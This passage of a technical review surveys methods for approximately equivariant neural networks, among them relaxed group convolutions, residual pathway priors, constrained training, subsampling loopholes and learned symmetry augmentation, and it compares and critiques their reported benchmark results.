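People often know the likely symmetry, such as rotation for a flowing fluid, and doubt only that it holds exactly. A strictly equivariant network can't learn that smoke rises faster on one side of a room, because its weights treat every direction alike. Relaxed networks start from the same known group but can depart from it to some extent, and training determines how far they do.

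### Relaxed group convolutions

In Cohen and Welling's group convolution, the weight that connects an input at h to an output at g depends only on g⁻¹h. With quarter turns, the connection from 90° to 0° therefore has the same weight as the connection from 180° to 90°. In their 2022 paper on imperfectly symmetric dynamics, Wang and colleagues loosen this sharing:

[f ⋆ Ψ](g) = Σ_h f(h) Σ_l w_l(h) Ψ_l(g⁻¹h), with l running from 1 to L.

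Each Ψ_l is an ordinary shared filter, and w_l(h) is a learned number that can vary between group elements. With a single filter (L = 1), the layer multiplies the input by w(h) and then applies an ordinary group convolution. If all four values of w are 1, the layer is exactly equivariant. If they are 1.2, 1, 1 and 1, the layer gives 20% more weight to input at the first orientation. With more filters, different filters can dominate at different orientations.

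The degree of symmetry therefore depends on how much the w_l(h) vary across the group. A regulariser discourages variation:

α Σ_l Σ_{g,h} |w_l(g) − w_l(h)|.

Training makes the weights differ only where this lowers the prediction error by more than it raises the penalty. The user chooses α and L. Three filters usually gave the best predictions.

Group convolutions become slow for large groups, so the paper also relaxes steerable convolutions, which build each filter from fixed patterns that already obey the rotation rule. An ordinary steerable layer learns one coefficient per pattern, but the relaxed layer lets each coefficient vary across the filter and again penalises the variation.

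The main test uses simulated smoke plumes on a 64×64 grid. In the rotation version, the smoke enters from different sides, and the buoyant force turns to match. The strength of the force also depends on where the smoke enters, which makes an otherwise exact symmetry under quarter turns only approximate. Each network takes ten past velocity fields as input and predicts the next twenty steps. The numbers below are root mean squared errors.

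| Network | Later times in the same simulations | New simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| Strictly rotation-equivariant | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Relaxed group convolution | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Relaxed steerable convolution | 0.80 | 0.67 |

An older design that feeds non-equivariant features into an equivariant network scored 0.82 and 0.68, so most of the gain seems to come from relaxing the symmetry in some way rather than from this particular method.

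The networks also predicted real measurements of air velocity in NASA jets. On regions of the jet not used in training, the relaxed steerable network had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.23 for an ordinary convolutional network and 0.27 for the strictly rotation-equivariant network. For scaling symmetry the gain was only 0.01, and on ocean currents all the networks performed about equally well.

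Wang and colleagues also made ten smoke datasets with increasing asymmetry and measured the equivariance error of the trained networks. The relaxed network's error followed the asymmetry in the data more closely than the other networks' errors did, while the strict network's error stayed at zero.

Romero and Lohit's partial group convolutions (2021) suit partial symmetries because they learn a range of transformations instead of varying the weights. Each layer learns a probability distribution over the group and computes its outputs only at elements drawn from it. A distribution spread over the whole circle gives full rotation equivariance, and one concentrated on 0° gives an ordinary convolution.

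### An equivariant path and a penalised free path

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, keep the equivariant layer intact and add an unconstrained layer beside it. The weight matrix becomes W = A + B, where A must be equivariant and B can be anything. Training minimises the prediction loss plus

‖A‖²/(2σ_a²) + ‖B‖²/(2σ_b²).

The user sets the two variances σ_a² and σ_b² according to how large they expect each part to be. The experiments on physical systems used 100,000 for A and 1 for B.

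Suppose the right answer is the 2×2 matrix with rows (1.2, 0) and (0, 0.8), which stretches horizontally and shrinks vertically. A matrix is equivariant under plane rotations only if its rows have the form (a, −b) and (b, a). The closest such matrix is the identity, and the remainder has rows (0.2, 0) and (0, −0.2). The squared entries of the identity sum to 2, so putting it in A adds a penalty of 2/200,000 = 0.00001. Those of the remainder sum to only 0.08, but putting it in B adds a penalty of 0.08/2 = 0.04, about 4,000 times as large. Training will therefore use B only for what A cannot represent. In the Bayesian reading, the prediction loss is summed over all the examples while the penalty stays fixed, so more data can justify a larger departure from symmetry.

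The preference for symmetry remains even if σ_b is larger than σ_a, because B can also represent equivariant matrices. Equivariant directions therefore have a total variance of σ_a² + σ_b², while all others have only σ_b².

Finzi and colleagues tested the method on two physical problems, each in three versions: with an exact symmetry, with a slightly broken one (by wind blowing on a double pendulum, for example), and with the wrong group built in. Over ten runs each, the combined network did about as well as the strictly equivariant one when the symmetry was exact, about as well as an ordinary network when the group was wrong, and better than both when the symmetry was approximate.

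Another test used shift symmetry, with a convolution as A and a fully connected layer as B. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the error was 37.6% for a fully connected network, 12.0% for a convolutional one and 12.6% for the combination. Further tests used tables of numbers reshaped into "images", where shift symmetry is meaningless. On a table of energy data, the mean squared error was 0.39 for the fully connected network, 1.34 for the convolutional one and 0.73 for the combination. The combination removed much of the error that the convolution added, but perhaps not all of it, as the runs varied too much to be sure.

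Results for simulated robots were also mixed. When networks predicted a robot's motion 100 steps ahead, the combination reduced the error from 3.9% to 2.75% for a swimming robot but raised it from 16% to 20% for a four-legged one.

The free path needs many weights. A 3×3 convolution filter has 9, but a fully connected layer between two 28×28 pictures has 784², or 614,656. Wang and colleagues say this is why the original version can't handle large inputs such as images. For their smoke test, they paired the rotation-equivariant layers with ordinary convolutions instead. This version scored 0.96 and 0.83 on the two rotation tests, worse than their own relaxed layers.

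### A penalty on an ordinary network

A third approach uses an ordinary network and puts the symmetry only in the loss. REMUL, from Elhag, Rusch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning*, minimises

α Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β Σᵢ ℓ(f(gᵢ·xᵢ), gᵢ·yᵢ),

with a new random transformation gᵢ for each example at every step. LieAugmenter's two main losses have the same form, but REMUL is given the group. Setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives ordinary augmentation. If the system is lopsided, the transformed answer g·y may be wrong, and β controls how much weight the network gives to it.

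The user can fix β and compare several values, or let the GradNorm algorithm adjust α and β during training. GradNorm compares the gradients of the two losses and how fast each loss is falling. This balances the two tasks but does not directly measure how symmetric the data are.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries*, penalise the weights instead of the outputs. Their projection-based equivariance regulariser (PER) adds, for each candidate group k and each layer,

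(λ_k/2) ‖vec(W) − Q_k Q_kᵀ vec(W)‖²,

and a similar term for the biases. Here vec(W) is the weight matrix written as one long list, and Q_kQ_kᵀ projects it onto the equivariant matrices. The penalty is therefore the squared size of the remainder, 0.08 in the example above, times λ_k/2. No second path is needed, and penalties for several groups can simply be added together.

All the λ_k start equal. Early in training, the software rescales each one by comparing its penalty R_k with the smallest:

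λ_k → λ_k · (R_min/R_k)^p, with p between 2 and 5.

If p = 3 and one group's penalty is twice the smallest, its coefficient falls to an eighth. In one run, the data were exactly symmetric about the vertical axis and only roughly symmetric about the two horizontal axes. The coefficient for the vertical axis stayed at 100, while those for the horizontal axes fell to 2.91 and 3.07.

That run comes from a synthetic task, predicting the moment of inertia of five particles. With the symmetry broken about the two horizontal axes, PER had a test error of 0.32, compared with 1.86 for a residual pathway prior, 2.69 for an ordinary network, and 46.32 for a network strictly equivariant to all rotations. PER also had a lower error than the strict network when the symmetry was exact, 0.27 compared with 1.13. The strict network already had the right symmetry in that case, so PER's advantage must come from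 something else, possibly easier training.

The same paper warns that a routine preprocessing step can break the rotation symmetry of the road data. Dividing each coordinate of a vehicle's path by its own standard deviation does this if east–west and north–south distances have different spreads.

Elhag and colleagues compared all these penalties with residual pathway priors on recordings of human motion. The task was to predict a person's movement using the initial positions and velocities. The candidate symmetry covered all three-dimensional rotations, but gravity breaks it. Each training set had 200 examples. The table shows mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, for simple networks of similar size.

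| Network | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly equivariant | 7.01 | 57.38 |
| Ordinary | 6.80 | 39.56 |
| Ordinary with augmentation | 6.37 | 40.23 |
| Residual pathway prior | 6.99 | 34.18 |
| PER | 7.48 | 33.03 |
| REMUL | 6.04 | 32.57 |

For running, all three relaxed methods beat both extremes, and their differences were within the variation between training runs. For walking, only REMUL beat the ordinary network, and PER came last, despite its large lead on the synthetic task.

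REMUL's results on molecules are harder to explain. For aspirin, a strictly equivariant network had an error of 14.41, an ordinary one 9.26 and REMUL 9.28. Elhag and colleagues suggest that aspirin's asymmetric shape may be the reason. This seems unlikely, because the laws of motion are the same in every orientation, whatever the molecule's shape. The strict network may be harder to train, or the ordinary one may benefit from an uneven distribution of orientations, like those Lawrence and colleagues found in standard molecular datasets.

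In *Symmetry From Scratch*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduce the symmetry through the starting weights instead of a penalty. They train an ordinary network to copy the outputs of an equivariant one, then train it on the real task with a term that discourages the weights from moving too far. When trained on centred MNIST digits and tested on shifted ones, the copy was 77.8% accurate, compared with 94.1% for a convolutional network and 14.7% for an ordinary one. On a task where the label also depended on whether the digit had moved left, the copy reached 97.3%, compared with 69.5% for the convolutional network.

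### Training under a constraint

All these penalties leave the user with weights to tune. Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, replace most of this tuning with a method called adaptive constrained equivariance (ACE). Each layer i again has two parts:

f_i = f_i^eq + γ_i f_i^neq,

where f_i^neq is unconstrained and γ_i is a single learned number. ACE minimises the prediction loss subject to γ_i = 0 in every layer. It does this by adding Σ λ_i γ_i to the loss, starting with γ_i = 1 and λ_i = 0. Each training step then

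1. adjusts the network's weights to lower the prediction loss,
2. moves γ_i down the gradient of the loss plus λ_iγ_i,
3. increases λ_i in proportion to γ_i.

The longer γ_i stays above zero, the larger λ_i grows and the harder it pushes γ_i down. If the symmetry fits the data, γ_i settles near zero, and removing the unconstrained part leaves an exactly equivariant network. If γ_i keeps oscillating or λ_i does not decay towards zero, the symmetry is probably too strict.

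For that case, a second version allows |γ_i| ≤ u_i and adds a penalty of ½ρu_i² for the slack u_i. At the solution, u_i = λ_i/ρ, so the layers where the constraint raises the loss most get the most slack. Suppose a layer's loss is ½k(γ − 0.3)², which is lowest at γ = 0.3. With ρ = 1, the value used in the paper, minimising the loss plus the penalty gives γ = 0.3k/(k + 1). This is 0.15 when k = 1 and 0.27 when k = 9, so a layer departs further from symmetry when keeping it would raise the loss more.

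Manolache and colleagues tested ACE on the same two human motions, using a network called EGNO:

| Version of EGNO | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly equivariant throughout | 8.5 | 35.3 |
| ACE, unconstrained part removed | 7.9 | 35.3 |
| ACE, unconstrained part kept | 7.5 | 32.6 |
| ACE with slack | 7.4 | 23.8 |

The improvement on running is large, though the equivariance error of the version with slack had fallen close to zero by the end of training. Either a very small departure was enough or the freedom early in training led to better weights. The comparison also leaves out ordinary networks, which have no built-in symmetry. Elhag and colleagues report 5.21 on walking for an ordinary Transformer. Their numbers may not be directly comparable with those in the ACE paper, since a strictly equivariant Transformer scored 10.85 on walking in their paper and 31.5 in the ACE paper.

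Letting a network break equivariance temporarily during training helps even when the symmetry is exact. On simulated particles that attract and repel one another, ACE reduced the error of an equivariant network from 0.0056 to 0.0038, and the final network was still exactly equivariant. An earlier method that shrinks γ on a fixed schedule reached 0.0049. However, the same flexible architecture trained with ordinary rotation augmentation also reached 0.0038, so on this task ACE improved on augmentation only by making the network exactly equivariant.

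These methods still need a second path in every layer during training. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, avoid this by adding a fixed signal, scaled by a number λ, to the input. For a three-dimensional object, the signal can be an arrow that does not turn with the object, so the network can tell how the object is oriented. The equivariance error is at most proportional to λ, so it shrinks to zero as λ does. They report that this matched or improved on strict training for five architectures, including one tested on the smoke data, with little overhead. The method always ends with exact symmetry, so it makes training easier but cannot fit an asymmetric system.

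Large pretrained networks need another approach. Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, compute which directions in a layer's weights are most sensitive to the transformation and remove those above a cut-off b. For rotations in the plane, the relative invariance error of a layer with one output is at most πb plus a remainder term. They report higher accuracy and lower equivariance error on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The user controls the degree of symmetry directly by choosing b, so it is not learned from the data.

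### Networks that are less exact than they look

Some networks relax their symmetry unintentionally. Common ways of shrinking an image inside a network break strict equivariance, as *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients* (2023) notes. That paper uses Bayesian model selection to choose the degree of symmetry in each layer. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert studied the consequences of broken equivariance in *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023).

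Suppose a layer shrinks a picture five pixels wide by taking the maximum in each 2×2 block. The blocks cover columns 1–2 and 3–4, and column 5 is left out. After a half turn, the layer leaves out what used to be column 1, so its output contains different numbers. For a square picture of width i, a window of width k and a step of s pixels, the layer is exactly equivariant to quarter turns only if

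(i − k) mod s = 0.

With k = 3 and s = 2, a width of 33 pixels satisfies the condition but a width of 32 does not. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small, supposedly rotation-invariant network to distinguish a picture from the same picture rotated by 90 degrees. The network did this perfectly when the pictures were 32 pixels wide but could not do it when they were 33 pixels wide.

Networks also use this loophole when their designers don't intend it. During training on ImageNet, the equivariance error in the last stage of a rotation-equivariant network rose above its value at random initialisation. Changing only the input size then made the same architectures either exactly or approximately equivariant. The table gives accuracy on the normal test images and average accuracy over those images rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

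| Dataset | Network | Normal orientation | Average over four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Approximate | 94.8% | 79.2% |
| | Exact | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| | Ordinary | 93.2% | 52.7% |
| ImageNet | Approximate | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| | Exact | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| | Ordinary | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| PatchCamelyon | Approximate | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| | Exact | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| | Ordinary | 85.4% | 82.4% |

The average includes the normal orientation, so it understates how much accuracy the approximate network loses on rotated images. On the other three orientations, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 works out at about 74%, almost 20 points below the exact network's.

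The approximate network gained 1.4 points over the exact network on upright CIFAR-10 photographs, where orientation carries information that an exact network cannot use. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, it gained 2.7 points. It gained nothing on ImageNet, whose photographs are also mostly upright, so relaxing a built-in symmetry does not always help, even when the symmetry doesn't match the data. When the training digits were rotated through the full circle, both networks were about 96.9% accurate.

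On PatchCamelyon, the last layers still became less equivariant during training, even though tissue has no natural orientation. The authors suggest that such networks may be exploiting unknown biases in the data. The difference in accuracy with the images in their original orientation is far too small to show any benefit.

Networks designed to be only approximately equivariant face a similar limit. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) found that a soft-equivariant network could at most close the gap in task error between familiar and unfamiliar orientations, and was never as exactly equivariant as a strict architecture.

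Choosing an input size that satisfies the condition in every layer closes the loophole for quarter turns without changing the architecture. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) offers a more general fix by making the subsampling layers themselves equivariant, though Edixhoven and colleagues note that these layers need extra computation.

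## Accuracy on transformations absent from training

Edixhoven and colleagues trained exactly equivariant networks only on upright photographs, and the networks were just as accurate on photographs turned by 90°. A short calculation shows that this is guaranteed for any exactly equivariant network whose task has the same symmetry. Learned symmetries are approximate, so the guarantee is weaker for them and experiments matter more.

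### Why exact equivariance gives equal error

Suppose a network f is equivariant, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x), and the task has the matching symmetry, so that the correct answer for g·x is g·y. Suppose also that the loss ℓ does not change when g acts on both the prediction and the answer. Distance is an example, because two points stay equally far apart when they rotate together. Then

ℓ(f(g·x), g·y) = ℓ(g·f(x), g·y) = ℓ(f(x), y).

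The first step uses the network's equivariance, and the second uses the property of the loss. Every example therefore has the same loss everywhere on its orbit, so the average error is the same at every angle.

Equivariance gives the network the same accuracy at new angles as at familiar ones, but that accuracy can be low. The calculation holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network. A classifier that labels every picture "3" is perfectly invariant, and it is wrong about 90% of the time at every angle. The calculation also does not cover differences in handwriting between the people who wrote the training digits and those who wrote the test digits.

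In 2026, Wang tested the equal-error result on world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. The study is small, with one author and experiments that fit on a laptop. Wang trained the networks on scenes within a 90° range of orientations, then rotated the test scenes to orientations outside that range. The equivariant network's worst error at an unseen orientation was 1.00 times its error at the familiar ones. For a larger ordinary network without augmentation, the ratio was 12.7 in two dimensions and 17.2 in three. On recorded movements of a real robot arm, the ratio was 1.000 for the equivariant network and about 11 for the ordinary one.

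The calculation guarantees a ratio of 1.00, so measuring it mainly checks that the code is correct, as Wang points out. The ordinary network's failure is more informative because it was not inevitable. Rotation augmentation over the whole group lowered that network's ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46, removing most of the problem without any special architecture.

The equivariant network was also not very accurate. In three dimensions, its squared error at every orientation was about 43% of the error from predicting no change. The ordinary network fitted the orientations in its training data at least as well.

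The result extends to controlling a robot if the planning procedure has the same symmetry as the network. In a simulator where a robot pushes a block to a target position, the error in the block's final angle was 9.6° larger at unseen orientations than at seen ones with the ordinary network, and 1.0° smaller with the equivariant network. Each figure comes from five separately trained models.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

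Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove a version of the result for networks that are not exactly equivariant. Let R(f) be the average loss on the original data and R_g(f) the average loss after g has transformed every example. Let C be the most that the loss can change when the prediction moves by one unit. Then

R_g(f) ≤ R(f) + C · E‖f(g·x) − g·f(x)‖₁.

The last factor is the average equivariance error for the transformation g. To prove the bound, we replace the prediction f(g·x) with g·f(x). This changes the loss by at most C times the distance between them, and the new loss ℓ(g·f(x), g·y) equals ℓ(f(x), y), as before. If the loss is ordinary distance, C is 1, so a network with an average error of 0.10 on familiar angles and an equivariance error of 0.03 for a turn of 150° has an average error of at most 0.13 after that turn.

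LieAugmenter's loss compares the prediction for a transformed input with the transformed correct answer, so it does not minimise this equivariance error directly. But if the network predicts y for x and g·y for g·x, then applying g to its first prediction gives its second. The equivariance error is therefore at most LieAugmenter's equivariance loss plus a multiple of the ordinary prediction error, and for classification that multiple is 1.

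This second step holds only on average over the transformations that the method samples. If it samples turns of up to 60°, low losses guarantee nothing about a turn of 150°. The theorem's losses are also averages over the whole population, and a large network can have a low loss on its training examples without having a low loss on new ones. For squared error, predictions and answers must also stay within a fixed range, because otherwise no single C is large enough. Classification accuracy can jump when a score changes slightly, so the bound does not apply to it directly.

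### Digits from the other half of the circle

Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits rotated by up to 90° either way and tested them on digits rotated further. For comparison, they also trained and tested on digits rotated through the full circle. All the methods except the group convolution use the same small convolutional network. The figures are average accuracies over three training runs.

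| Method | Full circle in both | Trained on one half, tested on the other |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 96.2% | 55.2% |
| Group convolution with quarter turns | 96.8% | 55.6% |
| Augerino+ | 96.9% | 57.7% |
| Augmentation with LieGAN's generator | 98.7% | 91.6% |
| LieAugmenter | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Oracle augmentation | 99.1% | 99.1% |

Without augmentation, the network gets almost half of the unfamiliar digits wrong. The ones it gets right probably include digits tilted only slightly past 90° and digits such as 0 and 8, which look much the same upside down. LieAugmenter achieves about four fifths of the oracle's accuracy gain over no augmentation.

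In the paper's own table, LieAugmenter's error rate on the unseen half is 9.2%, ten times the oracle's 0.9%, although the text states that it "matches oracle augmentation". LieAugmenter's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across the three runs, so its small deficit to LieGAN is weak evidence that LieGAN is better.

These accuracies come from averaging the predictions for several transformed copies of each test digit. A repeat of the experiment used only the original digit, which is faster at test time. LieAugmenter then reached 93.4%, LieGAN augmentation 85.0% and the oracle 98.4%.

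Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop on the unseen half. The more plausible is that the network and the generator learn together, so the network trains on poor augmentations until the generator improves, and 15 passes through the data may not be enough for it to recover. They also suggest that part of the drop comes from confusing 6s with 9s, which a network that learns the rotation more faithfully may do more often. This cannot explain the gap to the oracle, which uses the exact rotation and still scores 99.1%. Failure to learn the rotation also seems an unlikely cause, because the method's generator was close to the true one in every run.

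In this test, "unseen" rotations are those missing from the original training digits, which never lean by more than 90°. LieAugmenter, LieGAN augmentation and the oracle all turn the digits further during training. LieAugmenter infers a generator from the half circle of data, which gives the direction of the motion. A person decides how far to follow it by setting the coefficient range, which was 3 in this experiment. That choice relies on digits keeping their labels at larger angles, such as a 4 at 150°. This is true of digits, but the half circle of data doesn't confirm it.

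### An unexplained result for group convolutions

The 55.6% for the group convolution is hard to reconcile with the description of the network. According to the paper's appendix, the network's architecture makes it invariant to quarter turns. Every test digit leans between 90° and 180° either way, so turning it back by 90° brings it within the training range. A digit leaning by 130°, for example, becomes one leaning by 40°. An exactly invariant network must give both the same label, so the test digits would be no harder for it than new digits from the training half. The network scored 96.8% when it trained and tested on the full circle, so we would expect a similar score here.

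Santos-Escriche and colleagues' equivariant network did no better than their ordinary one, so it cannot have been exactly invariant. The appendix's only explanation is that quarter turns are a small part of the full rotation group, but the argument above shows that they are enough for this test. The cause may be the kind of subsampling error that Edixhoven and colleagues studied, though their approximate network still scored about 74% on turned CIFAR-10 photographs. The last layers could also be the cause, because the equivariant network was built to match the ordinary one layer for layer. If the ordinary network feeds its final feature map into a fully connected layer, the equivariant one does too, and it is not invariant because a quarter turn moves each feature to a different input of that layer. Either way, the result is not evidence that an equivariant architecture generalises poorly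 to unseen angles.

The equivariance errors in the same table are a poor guide to accuracy. On the half-circle test, Augerino+ had an error of 3.97, almost as low as the oracle's 3.87, although its accuracy was 41 points lower. LieGAN augmentation and the group convolution had almost the same error, 5.82 and 5.78, but accuracies of 91.6% and 55.6%. Two lists of probabilities can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so these errors must have been calculated from the networks' raw scores. Halving every raw score would halve the equivariance error without changing any predicted labels.

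### Two orbiting bodies

LieAugmenter came much closer to the oracle on a physics problem. The data simulate two equal masses in nearly circular orbits around each other, and the network predicts their next positions and momenta from the current ones. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained it on cases where the first body was in the top-left or bottom-right quadrant and tested it on the other two. A quarter turn takes the training quadrants to the test quadrants.

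They also included EMLP, a network that is exactly equivariant to the true rotations. The table shows mean squared errors multiplied by 100,000.

| Method | All quadrants in both | Unseen quadrants |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 516 | 1,860 |
| Augmentation with LieGAN's generator | 110 | 894 |
| Oracle augmentation | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| LieAugmenter | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| EMLP | 0.17 | 0.46 |

On unseen quadrants, LieAugmenter's error was about 500 times smaller than the error without augmentation, and it differed from the oracle's by no more than the variation between runs. EMLP's error was eight times smaller than LieAugmenter's, but EMLP took about two and a half times as long to train and must be given the symmetry in advance. Augerino+ failed, with errors in the thousands.

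LieGAN's weak result depends on how the search for generators was restricted. For these figures, the methods could search only for generators that act on each body's position and momentum separately. When a looser restriction allowed generators to mix the two bodies' positions with each other, and likewise their momenta, the error of LieGAN augmentation on unseen quadrants fell from 894 to 5.1. LieAugmenter did well under both restrictions and without any.

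Under the looser restriction, LieAugmenter learned a different generator from the usual one. It moves the first body in the direction Jq₁ − Jq₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the two positions and J is the quarter-turn matrix. The bodies have equal mass and are always on opposite sides of the centre, so q₂ = −q₁ and the motion is 2Jq₁, an ordinary rotation at twice the speed. If one body were heavier, the generator would turn them at different rates and would no longer be a symmetry. A generator can therefore work perfectly at unseen angles while still depending on an incidental property of the data, in this case the equal masses.

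In a harder version of the task, the model predicts three future steps from three past ones. LieAugmenter's error on unseen quadrants was 36.7 with the stricter restriction and 5.3 with the looser one, compared with 4.9 for the oracle and 1,450 without augmentation. LieAugmenter did not surpass the oracle on unseen quadrants under any restriction, although Santos-Escriche and colleagues state that it surpassed the oracle regardless of the restriction.

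### Carrying a symmetry from one class to another

In the half-circle test, none of the original training digits had the angles of the test digits. An ordinary network might do better if most classes appeared at every angle during training and only one class was missing some. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, investigated whether networks can use what they learn from the complete classes to recognise the incomplete class at its missing angles.

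One experiment used copies of every MNIST digit at eight rotations, 45° apart, but left the upright copies of one class, such as the 5s, out of the training set. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on new digits at the angles they had trained on. Their accuracy on upright 5s was considerably lower, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not improve it. Accuracy rose when the copies were closer together, and with enough angles the networks recognised digits in the missing pose.

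To explain this, Perin and Deny use the fact that training an extremely wide network by gradient descent is equivalent to kernel regression. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples:

ŷ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

The weights αᵢ are those that reproduce every training label. The architecture fixes the kernel, and in this limit training does not change it.

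Take a digit A with label +1 and a digit B with label −1, each in N poses, and arrange the 2N pictures alternately in a ring: A, B, A, B and so on. Suppose the similarity of two pictures depends only on how many steps apart they are. The matrix K of all the similarities then has waves around the ring as its eigenvectors. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 form the fastest of these waves, and λ_N is its eigenvalue. If one picture is missing from training, the error in its predicted label is

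ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩,

where ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all the eigenvalues.

The formula follows from a standard identity in kernel regression: the error for a missing example i is (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. Because the label pattern y is an eigenvector, K⁻¹y is y/λ_N. All positions on the ring are equivalent, so every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is the same and equals the average of 1/λ. The predicted label is the true label times 1 − ε, so it has the right sign only if ε is below 1.

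Suppose two digits have two poses each, and each picture has a similarity of 1 to itself, a to the other pose of the same digit, and b to both poses of the other digit. The similarity matrix has eigenvalues 1 + a + 2b, 1 − a (twice) and 1 + a − 2b, and the last corresponds to the label vector.

| Similarity to own other pose (a) | Similarity to other digit (b) | Error ε | Predicted label for a missing A |
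|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51 (wrong) |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 (barely right) |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 (right) |

In the top row, the missing pose of A looks more like B than like A's other pose, and the network labels it as B. It helps to make the two digits less alike, as in the middle row, or to make the poses of one digit more alike by using closer angles, as in the bottom row. These changes correspond to the theory's two conditions, that the classes are far enough apart and that the copies within each orbit are close enough to each other.

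Training on B in every pose does not help the network recognise A in a pose missing from training. The kernel regression does not carry over to A the fact that B keeps its label when rotated. The network succeeds only by interpolating between neighbouring poses of the same digit. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that is not already built into their architecture. Their theory correctly predicts success when the right symmetry is built in.

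Real digits do not form such a regular ring, so their similarities were averaged to force them into this pattern. Even so, the formula closely matched the exact kernel predictions for random pairs of digits. It also agreed qualitatively with a fully connected network of ordinary width trained in the usual way, but it failed for a convolutional network that averages over all positions at the end.

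A larger reservation is that the theory uses a kernel fixed before training, while the kernel of a real network changes quickly in the first few passes through the data, as Perin and Deny acknowledge. A network trained on thousands of object types seen from every side could in principle develop features that make rotated copies similar, so that its kernel no longer depends on the architecture alone. Experiments on MNIST cannot rule this out for large pretrained models. Perin and Deny do cite a 2025 comparison by Ollikka and colleagues, which found that people recognised objects in unusual poses better than the leading networks of the time and most vision-language models did.

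Methods such as LieAugmenter can carry a symmetry from some classes to others because they share one generator among all the classes. If the method learns from the 3s and 7s that rotation preserves labels, it also rotates the 5s, adding copies at the angle missing from the training set. This needs no change to the architecture. Perin and Deny cite theoretical results from 2024 showing that when an ensemble of networks is trained with full augmentation, its average prediction becomes equivariant, even for inputs unlike those in the training set. A single network trained the same way has no such guarantee.

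### Straightening images for a classifier that never saw them rotated

Augmentation requires retraining the classifier, but canonicalisation can leave it unchanged and turn each image to a familiar pose before classifying it. Urbano and colleagues tested RECON this way with classifiers trained on the original, upright MNIST and FashionMNIST images. They rotated the test images, giving each class the same range of rotations as in their recovery tests. They did the same with a molecule classifier, using three-dimensional rotations.

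| Step before the classifier | MNIST | FashionMNIST | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| Uncorrected autoencoder prototypes | 13.6% | 11.6% | 30.8% |
| EquiAdapt | 94.5% | 79.4% | 53.0% |
| RECON | 91.0% | 82.0% | 55.9% |

The uncorrected prototypes come from Winter and colleagues' autoencoder. Classifying them is much less accurate than classifying the original images, with accuracy on both image datasets falling almost to the 10% expected from guessing. Because the prototypes have arbitrary orientations, even digits that were nearly upright can reach the classifier at an unfamiliar angle. The prototypes would work if the classifier had also trained on them, but that would require retraining it.

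RECON uses the same autoencoder and differs only in the correction, so the correction is responsible for the whole improvement from 13.6% to 91.0% on MNIST. This is direct evidence that mapping every rotated copy to one prototype helps an existing classifier only if the prototype has an orientation the classifier was trained on.

EquiAdapt (Mondal et al., 2023) trains an equivariant network to choose the pose while the classifier stays fixed. It learns from class labels and from a term that favours the usual pose of the training images. RECON uses no labels and is trained separately from the classifier, so it can work with any classifier that takes the same kind of input without retraining. Labels gave no consistent advantage. EquiAdapt was 3.6 points better on MNIST, while RECON was better by 2.5 points on FashionMNIST and 3.0 on molecules. On molecules, even RECON improved on the unaided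 classifier by only 3.5 points.

Urbano and colleagues also compared RECON with Romero and Lohit's partial group convolutions, which learn how much rotation symmetry to keep in each layer. On FashionMNIST, the partial convolutions reached 67.7% accuracy, 14 points below RECON. We should expect this result if the networks were trained only on upright clothes, because keeping rotation symmetry would not help them fit such data.

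RECON's test is easier than LieAugmenter's in one respect, because RECON trained on rotated images, without their labels, even though the classifier did not. RECON could therefore learn how each kind of object varies before straightening new examples. The rotations were also centred on the upright position, so the average pose that RECON finds matches the upright images the classifier was trained on.

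None of the MNIST rotations exceeded 90°, so this test also leaves out the angles on which LieAugmenter was tested. RECON could not simply be extended to digits rotated by angles spread evenly around the full circle, because such digits have no natural pose. EquiAdapt avoids this problem because it takes the usual pose from the upright images used to train the classifier.

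## How much training data a symmetry saves

A rotation-invariant network can apply what it learns from an upright 3 to a 3 at any other angle, so it needs fewer examples than an ordinary network. For linear regression, which predicts an answer as a weighted sum of features, we can calculate the saving exactly.

### Twenty weights or five

Suppose a sensor measures the brightness of a picture at five distances from the centre, in four directions 90° apart, which gives 20 readings. The target is a weighted sum of these readings plus noise, and the sum stays the same when the picture is rotated by 90°. This rotation moves each reading to the next direction at the same distance, so the four weights at each distance must be equal. That leaves five unknown weights instead of 20.

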